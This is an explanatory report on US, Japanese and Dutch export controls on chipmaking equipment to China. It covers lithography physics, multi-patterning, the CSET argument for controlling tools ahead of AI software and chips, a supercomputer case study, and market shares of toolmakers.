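# Export controls on chipmaking equipment and the few countries that make it

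## Chipmaking tools and how export controls on them work

Chipmaking tools, which lawyers and the industry call semiconductor manufacturing equipment, are the machines that make, inspect and test computer chips. A handful of firms sell the advanced ones, and most are based in the United States, Japan or the Netherlands. Since 2019 the three governments have restricted what these firms may sell to China, beginning with one kind of machine and later adding dozens more. The stated aim is to keep China from making the most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models (AI chips).

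Some critics of the policy want tighter rules. Others think the rules push China into building its own tools faster, and allied governments resent American attempts to regulate their companies. These arguments depend on what each machine does, how far an older machine can stand in for a newer one, and what a government does when it "controls" an export.

### A wafer's path through a fab

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are thin polished discs of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an introduction written for the Dutch lithography firm ASML, describes one wafer's path from machine to machine.

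Deposition tools lay a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer. A coating tool then spreads photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light. In the next step, lithography, a machine called a scanner shines ultraviolet light through a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. The usual kind of resist becomes soluble where the light lands, and those areas wash away to leave a stencil. Etching tools cut the stencil's pattern into the film beneath with gases or chemical baths. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which makes patches of it into parts of transistors, the tiny switches that chips are built from.

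Between these steps, cleaning tools remove spent resist and stray particles, and inspection tools look for defects and measure whether each layer is in the right place. The cycle then repeats, because a chip has dozens of layers. The whole process takes hundreds to thousands of steps, depending on what counts as a step. At the end, testers check the finished circuits, a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, and packaging tools mount each chip on a base that connects it to external circuits.

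Tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Prices for a single machine start at around $5–10 million. *Semiconductor Processing*, an anonymous technical compendium, puts an etching chamber at $5–15 million and an inspection tool at $5–25 million, though these figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. Scanners cost far more. Quartz (2026) gives prices of about $380 million for ASML's newest model and $183 million for the previous generation.

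Lithography machines are the most expensive individually, but etching and deposition tools together take a larger share of equipment spending, at 40 to 50 per cent. Quartz puts lithography at about 20 per cent of the cost of an advanced plant, which would be a little over a quarter of equipment spending if IAPS's proportions hold. A fab needs all three, and production stops if any class of tool is missing.

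### Resolution

Lithography gets most of the attention because it limits how small the features on a chip can be. Engineers describe the limit by half-pitch: in a dense row of parallel lines, the pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. The formula, known as the Rayleigh criterion, is short:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

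The wavelength is that of the light. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The last term, k1, covers everything else about the process, such as the resist and the shape of the illumination. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical minimum.

Two kinds of scanner matter for export controls. Immersion DUV scanners use deep ultraviolet light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1, the limit for a lens in air. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, and only ASML sells them.

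| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Wavelength divided by aperture | 143 nm | 40.9 nm |
| Half-pitch at the floor (k1 = 0.25) | 35.7 nm | 10.2 nm |
| Resolution of an actual ASML machine | 36.5 nm | 13 nm |

The bottom row comes from a trade report, *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007), and a product catalogue, Environmental Expert's *ASML Veldhoven*. EUV light has a wavelength fourteen times shorter than the light in immersion scanners, but the physical limit on line width is only about three and a half times smaller, because EUV mirrors gather much less light than immersion lenses. That is still a large gain. The immersion machine in the table, which dates from 2007, was already within a nanometre of its physical limit, so for almost twenty years nobody has been able to make an immersion scanner that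 prints much finer lines in one pass.

The numbers in "7-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" chips are now just labels for nodes, or generations of manufacturing, though nodes were once named after a real length on the chip. No machine in the table can print features that small, and the same catalogue lists the 13-nanometre EUV scanner as a tool for the 5 and 3 nanometre nodes. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sorts logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) into three bands: advanced at 16/14 nanometres and below, foundational above that and up to 40, and legacy above 40. Most American controls target the advanced band.

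### Multi-patterning

If a fab cannot print lines close enough together in one pass, it can use several. In the simplest version, double patterning, engineers split a dense pattern into two sparser ones that the optics can resolve, then print the second in the gaps of the first.

Another version multiplies the lines without a second exposure. The fab prints a coarse row of temporary lines, deposits a film that coats their sides, and etches away the lines themselves, leaving two lines of film in place of each original. Repeating the process gives four lines, at a quarter of the original spacing. On the figures above, an immersion scanner that manages a pitch of 73 nanometres in one pass could reach about 36 by doubling and about 18 by quadrupling. Working processes stop short of that, but *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred's 2026 analysis of a Chinese patent application, describes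 quadrupling as effective for pitches under 30 nanometres. Deposition and etching tools do most of the extra work, which is one reason why controls on scanners alone leave chipmakers considerable scope to make finer lines.

According to *The Fab visualizations*, a popular account that relies on unnamed industry estimates, a 7-nanometre logic chip needs about nine exposures with EUV and 30 to 34 with immersion DUV. Each exposure requires its own coating, developing, etching and stripping, so the extra exposures keep each wafer in the fab longer, occupy more machines and create more chances for error. If each exposure spoiled one chip in a hundred, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 91 per cent of the chips would be good after nine exposures and about 71 per cent after 34.

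The other difficulty is alignment, which engineers call overlay. Patterns from separate passes have to interlock, and a second pass that lands a few nanometres off can ruin the layer. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reported that ASML worked to an overlay of 3.5 nanometres on the finished product for the 7-nanometre node and 2.4 for the 5-nanometre node. The 2007 scanner had an overlay of 4.6 nanometres on a single machine. Two immersion scanners with the same light and nearly the same resolution can therefore differ greatly in what a fab can do with them, which is why export rules use overlay as a threshold.

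TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the American firm Intel both made 7-nanometre products without EUV, though production took longer and yields (the share of chips that work) were probably lower. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has taken this approach further because it cannot buy EUV machines. In 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process and compared it with a chip from a TSMC process that uses some EUV. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* gives estimated densities of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC and 107.7 million for TSMC.

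That density is impressive for the older tool, but a teardown doesn't show how many chips SMIC threw away. SemiAnalysis judged that the Chinese process matched neither the cost nor the maturity of TSMC's. Xataka On's *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips* put SMIC's yield at about 30 per cent, when a process needs about 70 per cent to cover its costs. The yield figure is rough and comes from a minor outlet, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A fab without EUV can make advanced chips, but it makes fewer of them from the same number of wafers and machines, and they cost more.

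### AI chips and military AI

AI chips suffer from this penalty more than most products. They do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, so designers want to fit in as many transistors as possible, and each must use little power because data centres run thousands of these chips side by side. Smaller nodes help with both. *Selling the Forges of the Future* says of chips in general that a smaller node delivers the same computing for less electricity and space. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, states that TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process, and it treats EUV as critical to advanced logic chips.

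The processor also needs data delivered fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory supplies it from a stack of vertically wired memory chips right beside the processor. Making the individual memory chips requires fine lithography, and stacking them requires tools that etch narrow holes through each chip, fill the holes with metal and bond the layers together. China's access to this memory has become a separate dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that some experts regard the memory as a key chokepoint for Huawei's AI chips. A chokepoint is an input that a buyer needs, few suppliers sell, and nobody can soon replace.

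Governments justify the controls mostly by the military uses of advanced computing. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, summarizes the reasons American officials gave for their October 2022 rule. They wrote that advanced computing, including AI, could improve the speed and accuracy of Chinese military decisions, planning and logistics. They also cited autonomous weapons, the design and testing of nuclear weapons, and mass surveillance. Washington is also concerned about what it calls military-civil fusion, China's policy of turning commercial technology to military use, because it makes sales to civilian firms hard to separate from sales to the army.

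The argument is stronger for some of these uses than for others. Most chips inside weapons are not advanced. The House committee itself says that older nodes will remain ubiquitous in weapon systems because they are durable and cheap, and it wants controls on the tools for making those as well. The case for concentrating on advanced tools depends on the chips used in data centres to train large AI models, run simulations and sift surveillance data. Beijing rejects the whole approach, and in July 2026 it denounced new American proposals as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

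### Licences and the three kinds of control

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical data abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licence applications for chipmaking tools. Sellers can still export controlled tools if they get a licence, and their chances depend largely on the licensing policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application and may approve nearly all of them. Under a policy of denial, or the slightly softer "presumption of denial", they refuse by default.

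*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, Khan's 2020 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the controls into those that depend on the item and those that depend on the buyer or the use, which in practice gives three kinds.

**List-based controls** apply to specific items. If a machine fits a description on the Commerce Control List, the seller needs a licence to ship it to anyone in the country concerned. EUV scanners are the clearest example. The list has never been complete. Khan found that in 2020 it covered EUV scanners and some deposition tools and ion implanters, but no etching or inspection tools, and that officials approved most applications for the tools it did cover.

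**End-user controls** apply to particular buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and sellers may need a licence to send them even ordinary goods. In 2018 BIS listed the memory maker Fujian Jinhua over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its machines. Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. The company halted operations in 2019. Plenty of equipment had already arrived, so the case shows how much a fab depends on servicing, which is the installation, repair and calibration that toolmakers provide after a sale.

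**End-use controls** restrict a sale based on how the buyer will use the tool. Two older ASML immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, suit a fab that makes 28-nanometre chips, but with multi-patterning they can help make 7-nanometre chips. According to the House committee, the American rules in 2025 restricted these scanners for Chinese fabs making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below but let other Chinese fabs buy them. The committee worries that buyers order the scanners for a 28-nanometre line and then divert them. The United States claims authority over these Dutch machines through its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology.

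A single shipment can fall under all three kinds of control, and officials need different information to apply each one. To control a listed item, they need the machine's specifications. To control sales to a listed buyer, they need to know who is really behind an order. To control an end use, they need to know what happens inside a Chinese fab months or years after delivery.

### Chronology

- **Cold War:** The United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking tools to the Soviet bloc.
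- **1996:** These controls carry over into the Wassenaar Arrangement, now a forum of more than forty states that agrees lists of controlled goods by consensus; Russia is a member.
- **2019:** The first Trump administration persuades the Dutch government to block sales of EUV scanners to China, according to IAPS.
- **October 2022:** BIS restricts advanced chips and a much wider range of tools, along with some work by Americans in Chinese fabs.
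- **2023:** Japan and the Netherlands adopt controls of their own. The Dutch rule, which extends to some DUV tools, takes effect in September, by the dates in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools, including some that fabs use for old and new chips alike, and puts 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List, as the Congressional Research Service records.
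- **2026:** Congress considers the MATCH Act. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) describes a bill that would cover immersion DUV scanners and the servicing of machines already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their rules. At the start of December it was still before Congress, and Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that five other EU governments had backed the Dutch in opposing it.

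## Why analysts proposed controlling the tools rather than AI software or chips

The proposal to slow China's AI by controlling tools came out of a public consultation. In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that mattered to national security and were not yet controlled. That November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public which technologies to include. Its notice listed 14 categories, with 12 subcategories under artificial intelligence, among them computer vision, speech processing and AI chips (Abdelhady 2020, *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*). Many respondents complained that the categories were too broad.

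One reply, dated 10 January 2019, came from Matheny, the director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also published Khan's study. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) advised the department to leave AI software and AI chips largely alone and to control the machines that make the chips. A year later, Flynn (2020) expanded the letter into a CSET brief, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. Both texts describe the tools as "relatively easy to define, monitor, track, and control".

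### The argument for tools

Neither author numbered the premises, but the argument needs six of them.

1. A few firms make the tools, and all of them are in democracies. Matheny credited American, Japanese and Dutch firms with 47, 30 and 17 per cent of the world market, so three governments could close off nearly all of the supply. Flynn added that the supplier countries are American allies. Neither author asked whether allies would actually adopt the same rules.

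2. The tools are hard to copy. Matheny pointed to hundreds of billions of dollars in research and decades of production experience. Flynn's example was ASML, which built only a few dozen of its most advanced scanners a year at $116 million each and had a long backlog, despite employing the most experienced people in the field. A newcomer would presumably do worse.

3. The tools are easy to define. A machine has properties that an engineer can measure and a lawyer can write into a rule. Flynn noted that the Wassenaar and American control lists already had a category for them. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, later conceded a limit: a scanner belongs to a particular range of nodes, but some other tools serve old and new nodes alike, so a rule cannot easily pick out the advanced ones.

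4. The tools are easy to monitor. There are few sellers and few machines, and each machine costs a great deal. Khan added that toolmakers typically help to install what they sell, so the seller knows where a machine starts its working life.

5. The tools are hard to smuggle or steal. They are big and fragile, and Matheny thought that with so much money at stake a theft would hardly go unnoticed. Khan wrote in 2021 that there was no precedent for anyone in China diverting a tool from one fab to another.

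6. Earlier controls had not led China to make its own tools. Matheny put this down to the difficulty of production.

The sixth premise had the least evidence behind it, because officials were still approving most licences. Until 2016, Flynn noted, SMIC even belonged to the Validated End-User programme, which let it import American tools without the normal review. Buyers have little reason to look for substitutes when controls rarely stop a sale, so no one could tell from the record up to 2019 how China would respond to a real refusal.

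If all six premises hold, the supplier countries can decide who makes advanced chips. China would then have to keep buying its AI chips from firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The analysts wanted China to remain a customer rather than be cut off from these chips, because a government can attach conditions to a sale and refuse buyers it distrusts, such as an army or a surveillance agency.

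That makes the argument a comparative one. Tools are "relatively" easy to control, and the comparison is with software and with the chips themselves.

### The case against controlling software

Matheny's first objection to software controls was that people can copy software, send it abroad or steal it far more easily than they can move a machine. He also doubted that anyone could write a workable list of the algorithms, model designs, datasets and parameter weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that make up AI. A vague rule would lead careful researchers to share too little and let reckless ones avoid complying.

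Matheny's other objections concerned harm to the United States. American companies fund much of AI research from their profits, and small firms would find compliance hardest. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. Under American law, showing controlled technical data to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", so a wide control on AI could shut foreign researchers out of American laboratories. Matheny also feared that controls would damage the government's already fragile relations with AI companies.

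Flynn refined the case by dividing software into two kinds. General-purpose software meant the free libraries that researchers build with, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, which Flynn compared to a machinist's shop. Companies gave these libraries away because outside developers improved them without pay and new employees arrived already trained, so no company would want to guard them.

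Application-specific software is a trained system that does one narrow job. Its developers spent money on data and training and earned it back through sales, so they had strong reason to prevent copying. Matheny and Flynn both accepted controls on some products of this kind. Matheny named police and intelligence products, components for automated censorship, and biometric systems for mass surveillance. Flynn added militarily sensitive datasets and thought that existing rules already covered most of the need. Abdelhady notes that BIS had recently adopted one narrow control, a January 2020 restriction on software that automates the analysis of geospatial images.

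The leading AI models of 2026 don't fit this division. They are trained systems, but they do thousands of different jobs. Their developers mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, as Flynn expected owners of specialised products to do. When Flynn wrote, one non-profit had caused an outcry among researchers by withholding a trained model. Withholding models is now ordinary commercial practice at the top American firms.

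This change weakens the objection about definition. "AI" is still unworkable as a legal category, but a named company's finished model is a particular set of files. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on the latest models from the American developer Anthropic. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quoted a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to concerns about its Fable 5 release. So Washington can control the export of a frontier model. The official's language also suggests that Matheny was right to worry about relations with the industry.

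The objection that AI software is easy to copy has held up better. Model weights can be stolen over a network, whereas stealing a lithography scanner would take lorries and a crew of engineers. Developers also lose control of weights once they release them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam still sees a role for export controls on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Controlling weights also raises a constitutional problem that controlling etching machines does not. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in either case.

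The 2019 advice therefore still looks sound for methods, code libraries and published weights, but no longer for closed weights, which are valuable, guarded by their owners and possible for a regulator to identify. Closed weights are still much easier to move than chipmaking tools.

### The case against controlling chips first

Chips are physical objects, so most of the objections to software controls do not apply to them. But Matheny and Flynn worried that restricting chip sales would lead China to make its own. China was a huge customer for foreign chips. If Washington cut off the supply, that demand would pass to Chinese designers and fabs, which would gain the money and experience they lacked. The United States would lose sales and, later, influence, even though most of the chips it sold had nothing to do with weapons or repression. Matheny thought controlling chip designs would not help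 much either, because designs are easy to steal and many people know how to make them.

Flynn concluded from this that governments should control the tools first. Once China could not build advanced fabs, it would be unable to replace the foreign chips it was denied, and narrow controls on chips would start to work. Controls on chips alone would give Chinese fabs new customers and leave them free to buy the machines to serve those customers.

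Both authors tested the claim on one case. In their account, export controls stopped Intel in 2016 from shipping its Xeon processors to China for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. China installed its own processor, the SW26010, and less than a year and a half later TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, a title it kept for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars to the Chinese processor industry.

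The example mixes up two machines and gets the date wrong. Intel said in April 2015 that the Commerce Department had already refused it a licence (The Register, 2015). The computer scientist Jack Dongarra, an author of the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, listed the four blocked organisations in a September 2016 slide deck (Dongarra, in *International HPC Activities*): the national supercomputing centres in Guangzhou, Tianjin and Changsha, and the National University of Defense Technology. TaihuLight was in Wuxi, which was not on the list.

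Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the embargo on Intel's chips "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline", because the designers had already chosen a Chinese processor from the ShenWei series. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) traces that series back to at least 2006 and counts TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, as the fourth generation. An earlier ShenWei chip had been running a smaller supercomputer in Jinan since 2011.

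The refusal did affect Tianhe-2, the Guangzhou machine that led the world ranking before TaihuLight. It ran entirely on Intel parts, and its owners planned to add more of them in 2015 to double its speed to 110 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. Without a licence, they replaced the Xeon Phi, the accelerator chip that did most of the calculating, with the Chinese-designed Matrix-2000. TOP500's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* reports that the new chip was more than twice as fast as the old one. But the upgraded machine's main processors were still Intel's, and the work ran late. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* reported in September 2017 that the upgrade was about a quarter complete and due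 to finish that November.

| | TaihuLight | Tianhe-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Wuxi | Guangzhou |
| On the American list of 2015 | No | Yes |
| Chips planned before the refusal | Chinese SW26010 | Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi |
| Chips in the finished machine | Chinese SW26010 | Intel Xeon and Chinese Matrix-2000 |
| Effect of the refusal on timing | Probably none | About two years' delay |

Tianhe-2 is the better test, and it gives Matheny and Flynn some support, because the refusal of a chip led to a Chinese replacement, the Matrix-2000. The refusal also seems to have changed Chinese policy. Dongarra's slides summarize the attitude that followed as "Anything but from the US", and an interview published by the SC16 conference (2016) describes heavy Chinese investment in supercomputing research after the block. Feldman, who doubted that the embargo had any effect on TaihuLight, agreed that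 it had prompted a more concerted effort. It is hard to tell how much of the substitution would have happened anyway, since WikiChip, a reference site on processors, records that the Matrix-2000 was in planning before the ban.

Building a state supercomputer is also very different from creating a market for AI chips. TaihuLight needed 40,960 processors, all for one government-backed customer. By Dongarra's figures, the whole project, including the building and software, cost about $280 million, so TaihuLight alone can hardly have brought Chinese chip designers the "hundreds of millions" they supposedly gained. The SW26010 matched Intel's newest Xeon Phi in peak speed but had little more than a quarter of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. Users had to rewrite their programs to use much of that speed. Adapting one atmospheric model took ten people and increased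 its code from 20,000 lines to 100,000. A national laboratory can accept that work for the sake of a record or a weapons programme, but a company that rents out computing power has to consider cost and whether its customers' software will run.

In an endnote, Flynn cites a source that named SMIC as the maker of the SW26010, and SMIC had bought much of its equipment from the United States. American tools may therefore have helped China get around an American ban on chips. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* also names SMIC as the manufacturer. If SMIC did make the chip, that is a good argument for controlling tools, though more of them than governments later controlled. Dongarra gives the chip's process as 28 nanometres, and most American tool controls target finer nodes, so they would not have stopped SMIC from making it.

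### From CSET to Washington

In November 2019, before Flynn's brief came out, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up the year before, recommended controls on chipmaking tools in an interim report. As Abdelhady summarizes it, the commission's reasoning was much like Matheny's. The commission also wanted more public money for American chip research, to reduce the harm to industry.

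In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a Brookings Institution paper, Khan and Flynn (2020) proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse by default to sell China any lithography tool capable of 45 nanometres or below. They also proposed that the allies keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, so that those sales would not go to Chinese fabs.

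Khan and Flynn estimated that the controls would reduce China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 per cent to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent after adjusting for how advanced the capacity was. They assumed that China would lose all its fabs at 45 nanometres and below as their imported tools wore out. They expected toolmakers to lose little in the long run, because the world would want the same number of chips and other buyers would purchase the machines to make them. The forecast has never been fairly tested, because governments never adopted a threshold that strict.

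Khan's 2021 paper set out a decision tree. Governments would first restrict exports of tools and materials. If that kept China dependent on imported chips, they would add controls on chips for the Chinese army, the security services and other dangerous users. If it failed, they could restrict the American software that engineers use to design chips. Khan warned strongly against a general ban on chip sales. Chinese companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion in Chinese state subsidies to the domestic chip industry. A broad ban could redirect far more money to Chinese chipmakers than Beijing was giving them.

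The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in its final report's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), expected controls on algorithms to fail because algorithms were so widely available, and expected sweeping chip controls to hurt American industry. It recommended targeting mainly high-end tools, with a presumption of denial for EUV and immersion DUV scanners, hoping to keep China two generations behind. For AI chips, it asked only for reporting requirements and controls on their use in mass surveillance.

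Some in Washington doubted the whole approach. The think tank CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China. It argued that China had invested in chips for decades and had a strong technical workforce, and that the United States was no more likely to keep it out of basic chipmaking than it had been to keep out Japan or Korea. This argument is compatible with a narrow control on the most advanced tools but much harder to reconcile with a 45-nanometre threshold.

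In October 2022 the US government followed the advice to control tools, but not the advice about the order in which to impose controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, the computers that contain them and certain chipmaking tools in a single rule. The chip controls were also broader than CSET had recommended, because they covered the chips themselves and not only sales to dangerous users. A year later the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced an update to the chip and tool controls together.

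There was a reasonable case for restricting chip sales sooner. Tool controls work slowly because machines already in China keep running for years, and in the meantime a Chinese laboratory could have bought as many American AI chips as it could afford. A policy aimed at the fabs of 2030 would have done little for an official worried about the models China would train in 2023 or 2024. CSET's plan prioritized long-term dependence, which meant several more years of nearly open chip sales.

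But controlling chips and tools at the same time brought back the problem Flynn had described. The chip controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to order from Chinese suppliers, while the tool controls still had large gaps. China already couldn't buy EUV scanners, but the Dutch licence requirement for some immersion scanners took effect almost a year after the American chip rule, the reverse of the order CSET had advised.

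## Which firms and countries make the tools

Matheny put the United States' share of the chipmaking equipment market at 47 per cent, Japan's at 30 per cent, the Netherlands' at 17 per cent, and South Korea's and Germany's at under 3 per cent each. These figures describe the market of about 2015. Flynn repeated the list in 2020 and concluded that democracies had a "virtual monopoly". A later CSIS blog post, *AI Export Controls for National Security*, still gave the first three figures in the present tense.

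### Where the figures came from

Matheny took them from the International Trade Administration's *2016 Top Markets Report Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2016), a guide that the US Commerce Department wrote for American exporters. The main shares are simple divisions. The International Trade Administration put world sales in 2015 at about $36.6 billion and split them by supplier country:

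- United States: 17.1 / 36.6 = 47 per cent
- Japan: 11.0 / 36.6 = 30 per cent
- Netherlands: 6.4 / 36.6 = 17 per cent
- Everyone else: 2.1 / 36.6 = 6 per cent

The total agrees with the $36.53 billion that SEMI, the industry's trade association, reported for that year. Besides advanced tools, SEMI's figure includes packaging and testing machines, equipment for making blank wafers, and fab facilities, for both old and new nodes. The shares therefore cover equipment sales to the whole chip industry, and a fab making 5-nanometre processors might have quite different suppliers.

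The country figures count sales by where a company has its headquarters, so a machine that an American firm assembled in Singapore would count as American. The chart that gives the dollar amounts has "production" in its title, but the accompanying text attributes the sales to companies, and the Dutch figure comes from press releases by ASML and ASM International.

The figures for South Korea and Germany are less reliable. They come from a separate December 2014 estimate, which covered only tools for integrated circuits and put each country at 3 per cent or less. It put China at 0.5 per cent or less.

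Sales figures from Gartner (2017), a market research firm, give a partial measure of how concentrated the industry was. They cover only the tools that process wafers, a market of $33.6 billion in 2015 and $37.4 billion in 2016. Subtracting the smaller firms in its ranking leaves the five largest with 66 per cent of sales in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2016. Smaller companies had the remaining third or so, though many of them were Japanese.

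### The market in 2025 and 2026

Annual sales have almost quadrupled since then, reaching $135.1 billion worldwide in 2025 (SEMI, 2026). Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $48.84 billion, 45 per cent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). The industry sold less than that in the whole of 2015.

SEMI's public totals sort these sales by the buyer's region, so new shares for the supplier countries have to come from the toolmakers' own revenues. The Dutch share is the easiest to work out because most of it is ASML. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives sales of €24.5 billion for machines and €8.2 billion for service and upgrades. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the company's revenue at $27.5 billion in a world market of $136.2 billion. At $1.12 to the euro, roughly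 the average rate that year, $27.5 billion is what the machines alone would come to, so TechInsights seems to have left out service. On that basis:

ASML's share = 27.5 / 136.2 = 20 per cent

The Netherlands' share has grown by at least three percentage points in ten years, since adding ASM International would raise the Dutch total slightly. ASML's sales in 2025, including service, were about $36.6 billion, as much as the combined sales of all the world's toolmakers in 2015.

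American firms earned at least 47 per cent of the five largest toolmakers' combined revenue in the first half of 2025, based on figures from the research firm CINNO republished by the brokerage Webull. The five had revenue of nearly $54 billion, of which ASML had about $17 billion and the American firm Applied Materials about $13.7 billion. The remaining $23.3 billion went to Lam Research (American), Tokyo Electron (Japanese) and KLA (American), in descending order. Tokyo Electron ranked below Lam, so it had at most half of that, which leaves at least $25.3 billion for the three American firms. If the last three firms had equal revenue, the American share would be 54 per cent.

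This share covers the top five toolmakers, not the world market, so it understates Japan, whose other large toolmakers rank lower. But it is not evidence that the United States has lost its lead.

The Dutch gain may not have lasted through 2026. At the start of the year, ASML forecast sales of €34–39 billion, an increase of 4 to 19 per cent. If the market grew at the rate SEMI reported for the third quarter, ASML's share will have fallen unless its sales were well above that forecast.

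The largest change since 2015 is the arrival of Chinese firms. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* estimates that they supplied 3.2 per cent of the world's tools by value in 2023, and 9.6 per cent of what fabs in China bought. The brokerage Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 per cent. These estimates reveal little about advanced tools, because Chinese firms were selling almost entirely to fabs making older chips. CSIS had no data on Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts.

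NAURA, a state-backed maker of etching and deposition tools, is the biggest Chinese toolmaker. CINNO put its revenue at about $2.2 billion for the first half of 2025. Twice that is about 3 per cent of TechInsights' world total, so NAURA alone may now have as large a share of the market as the whole Chinese industry had in 2023. AMEC, another leading Chinese toolmaker, specialises in etching.

NAURA's exact world rank is less certain. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) cites a ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net that places NAURA fifth in 2025, up from eighth in 2022. TechInsights places KLA fifth, and CINNO had NAURA seventh at mid-year. Global Net may have left KLA out. Some of NAURA's sales are also unrelated to chips. People in the industry told CSIS that batteries and solar cells brought in about 18 per cent of its revenue.

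### Shares by type of tool

National totals add together machines that cannot replace one another, so the useful question is who sells each type.

Research firms sell most of these figures to subscribers. Entries in the table below that use words instead of a percentage are based on the companies' general standing in the industry and are less certain.

| Type of tool | Leading firm | Country | Share | Nearest rival |
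|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | None |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML | Netherlands | Large majority | Nikon (Japan) |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Japan | 91% | Screen (Japan) |
| Etching | Lam Research | United States | Largest | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition | Applied Materials | United States | Largest | Lam Research (United States) |
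| Inspection and measurement | KLA | United States | Majority | Applied Materials (United States) |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials | United States | Largest | Axcelis (United States) |
| Mask writing with many electron beams | IMS Nanofabrication | Austria | Large majority | NuFlare (Japan) |
| Mask inspection with EUV light | Lasertec | Japan | 100% | None; KLA (United States) inspects masks by other methods |
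| Chip testing | Advantest | Japan | Majority | Teradyne (United States) |

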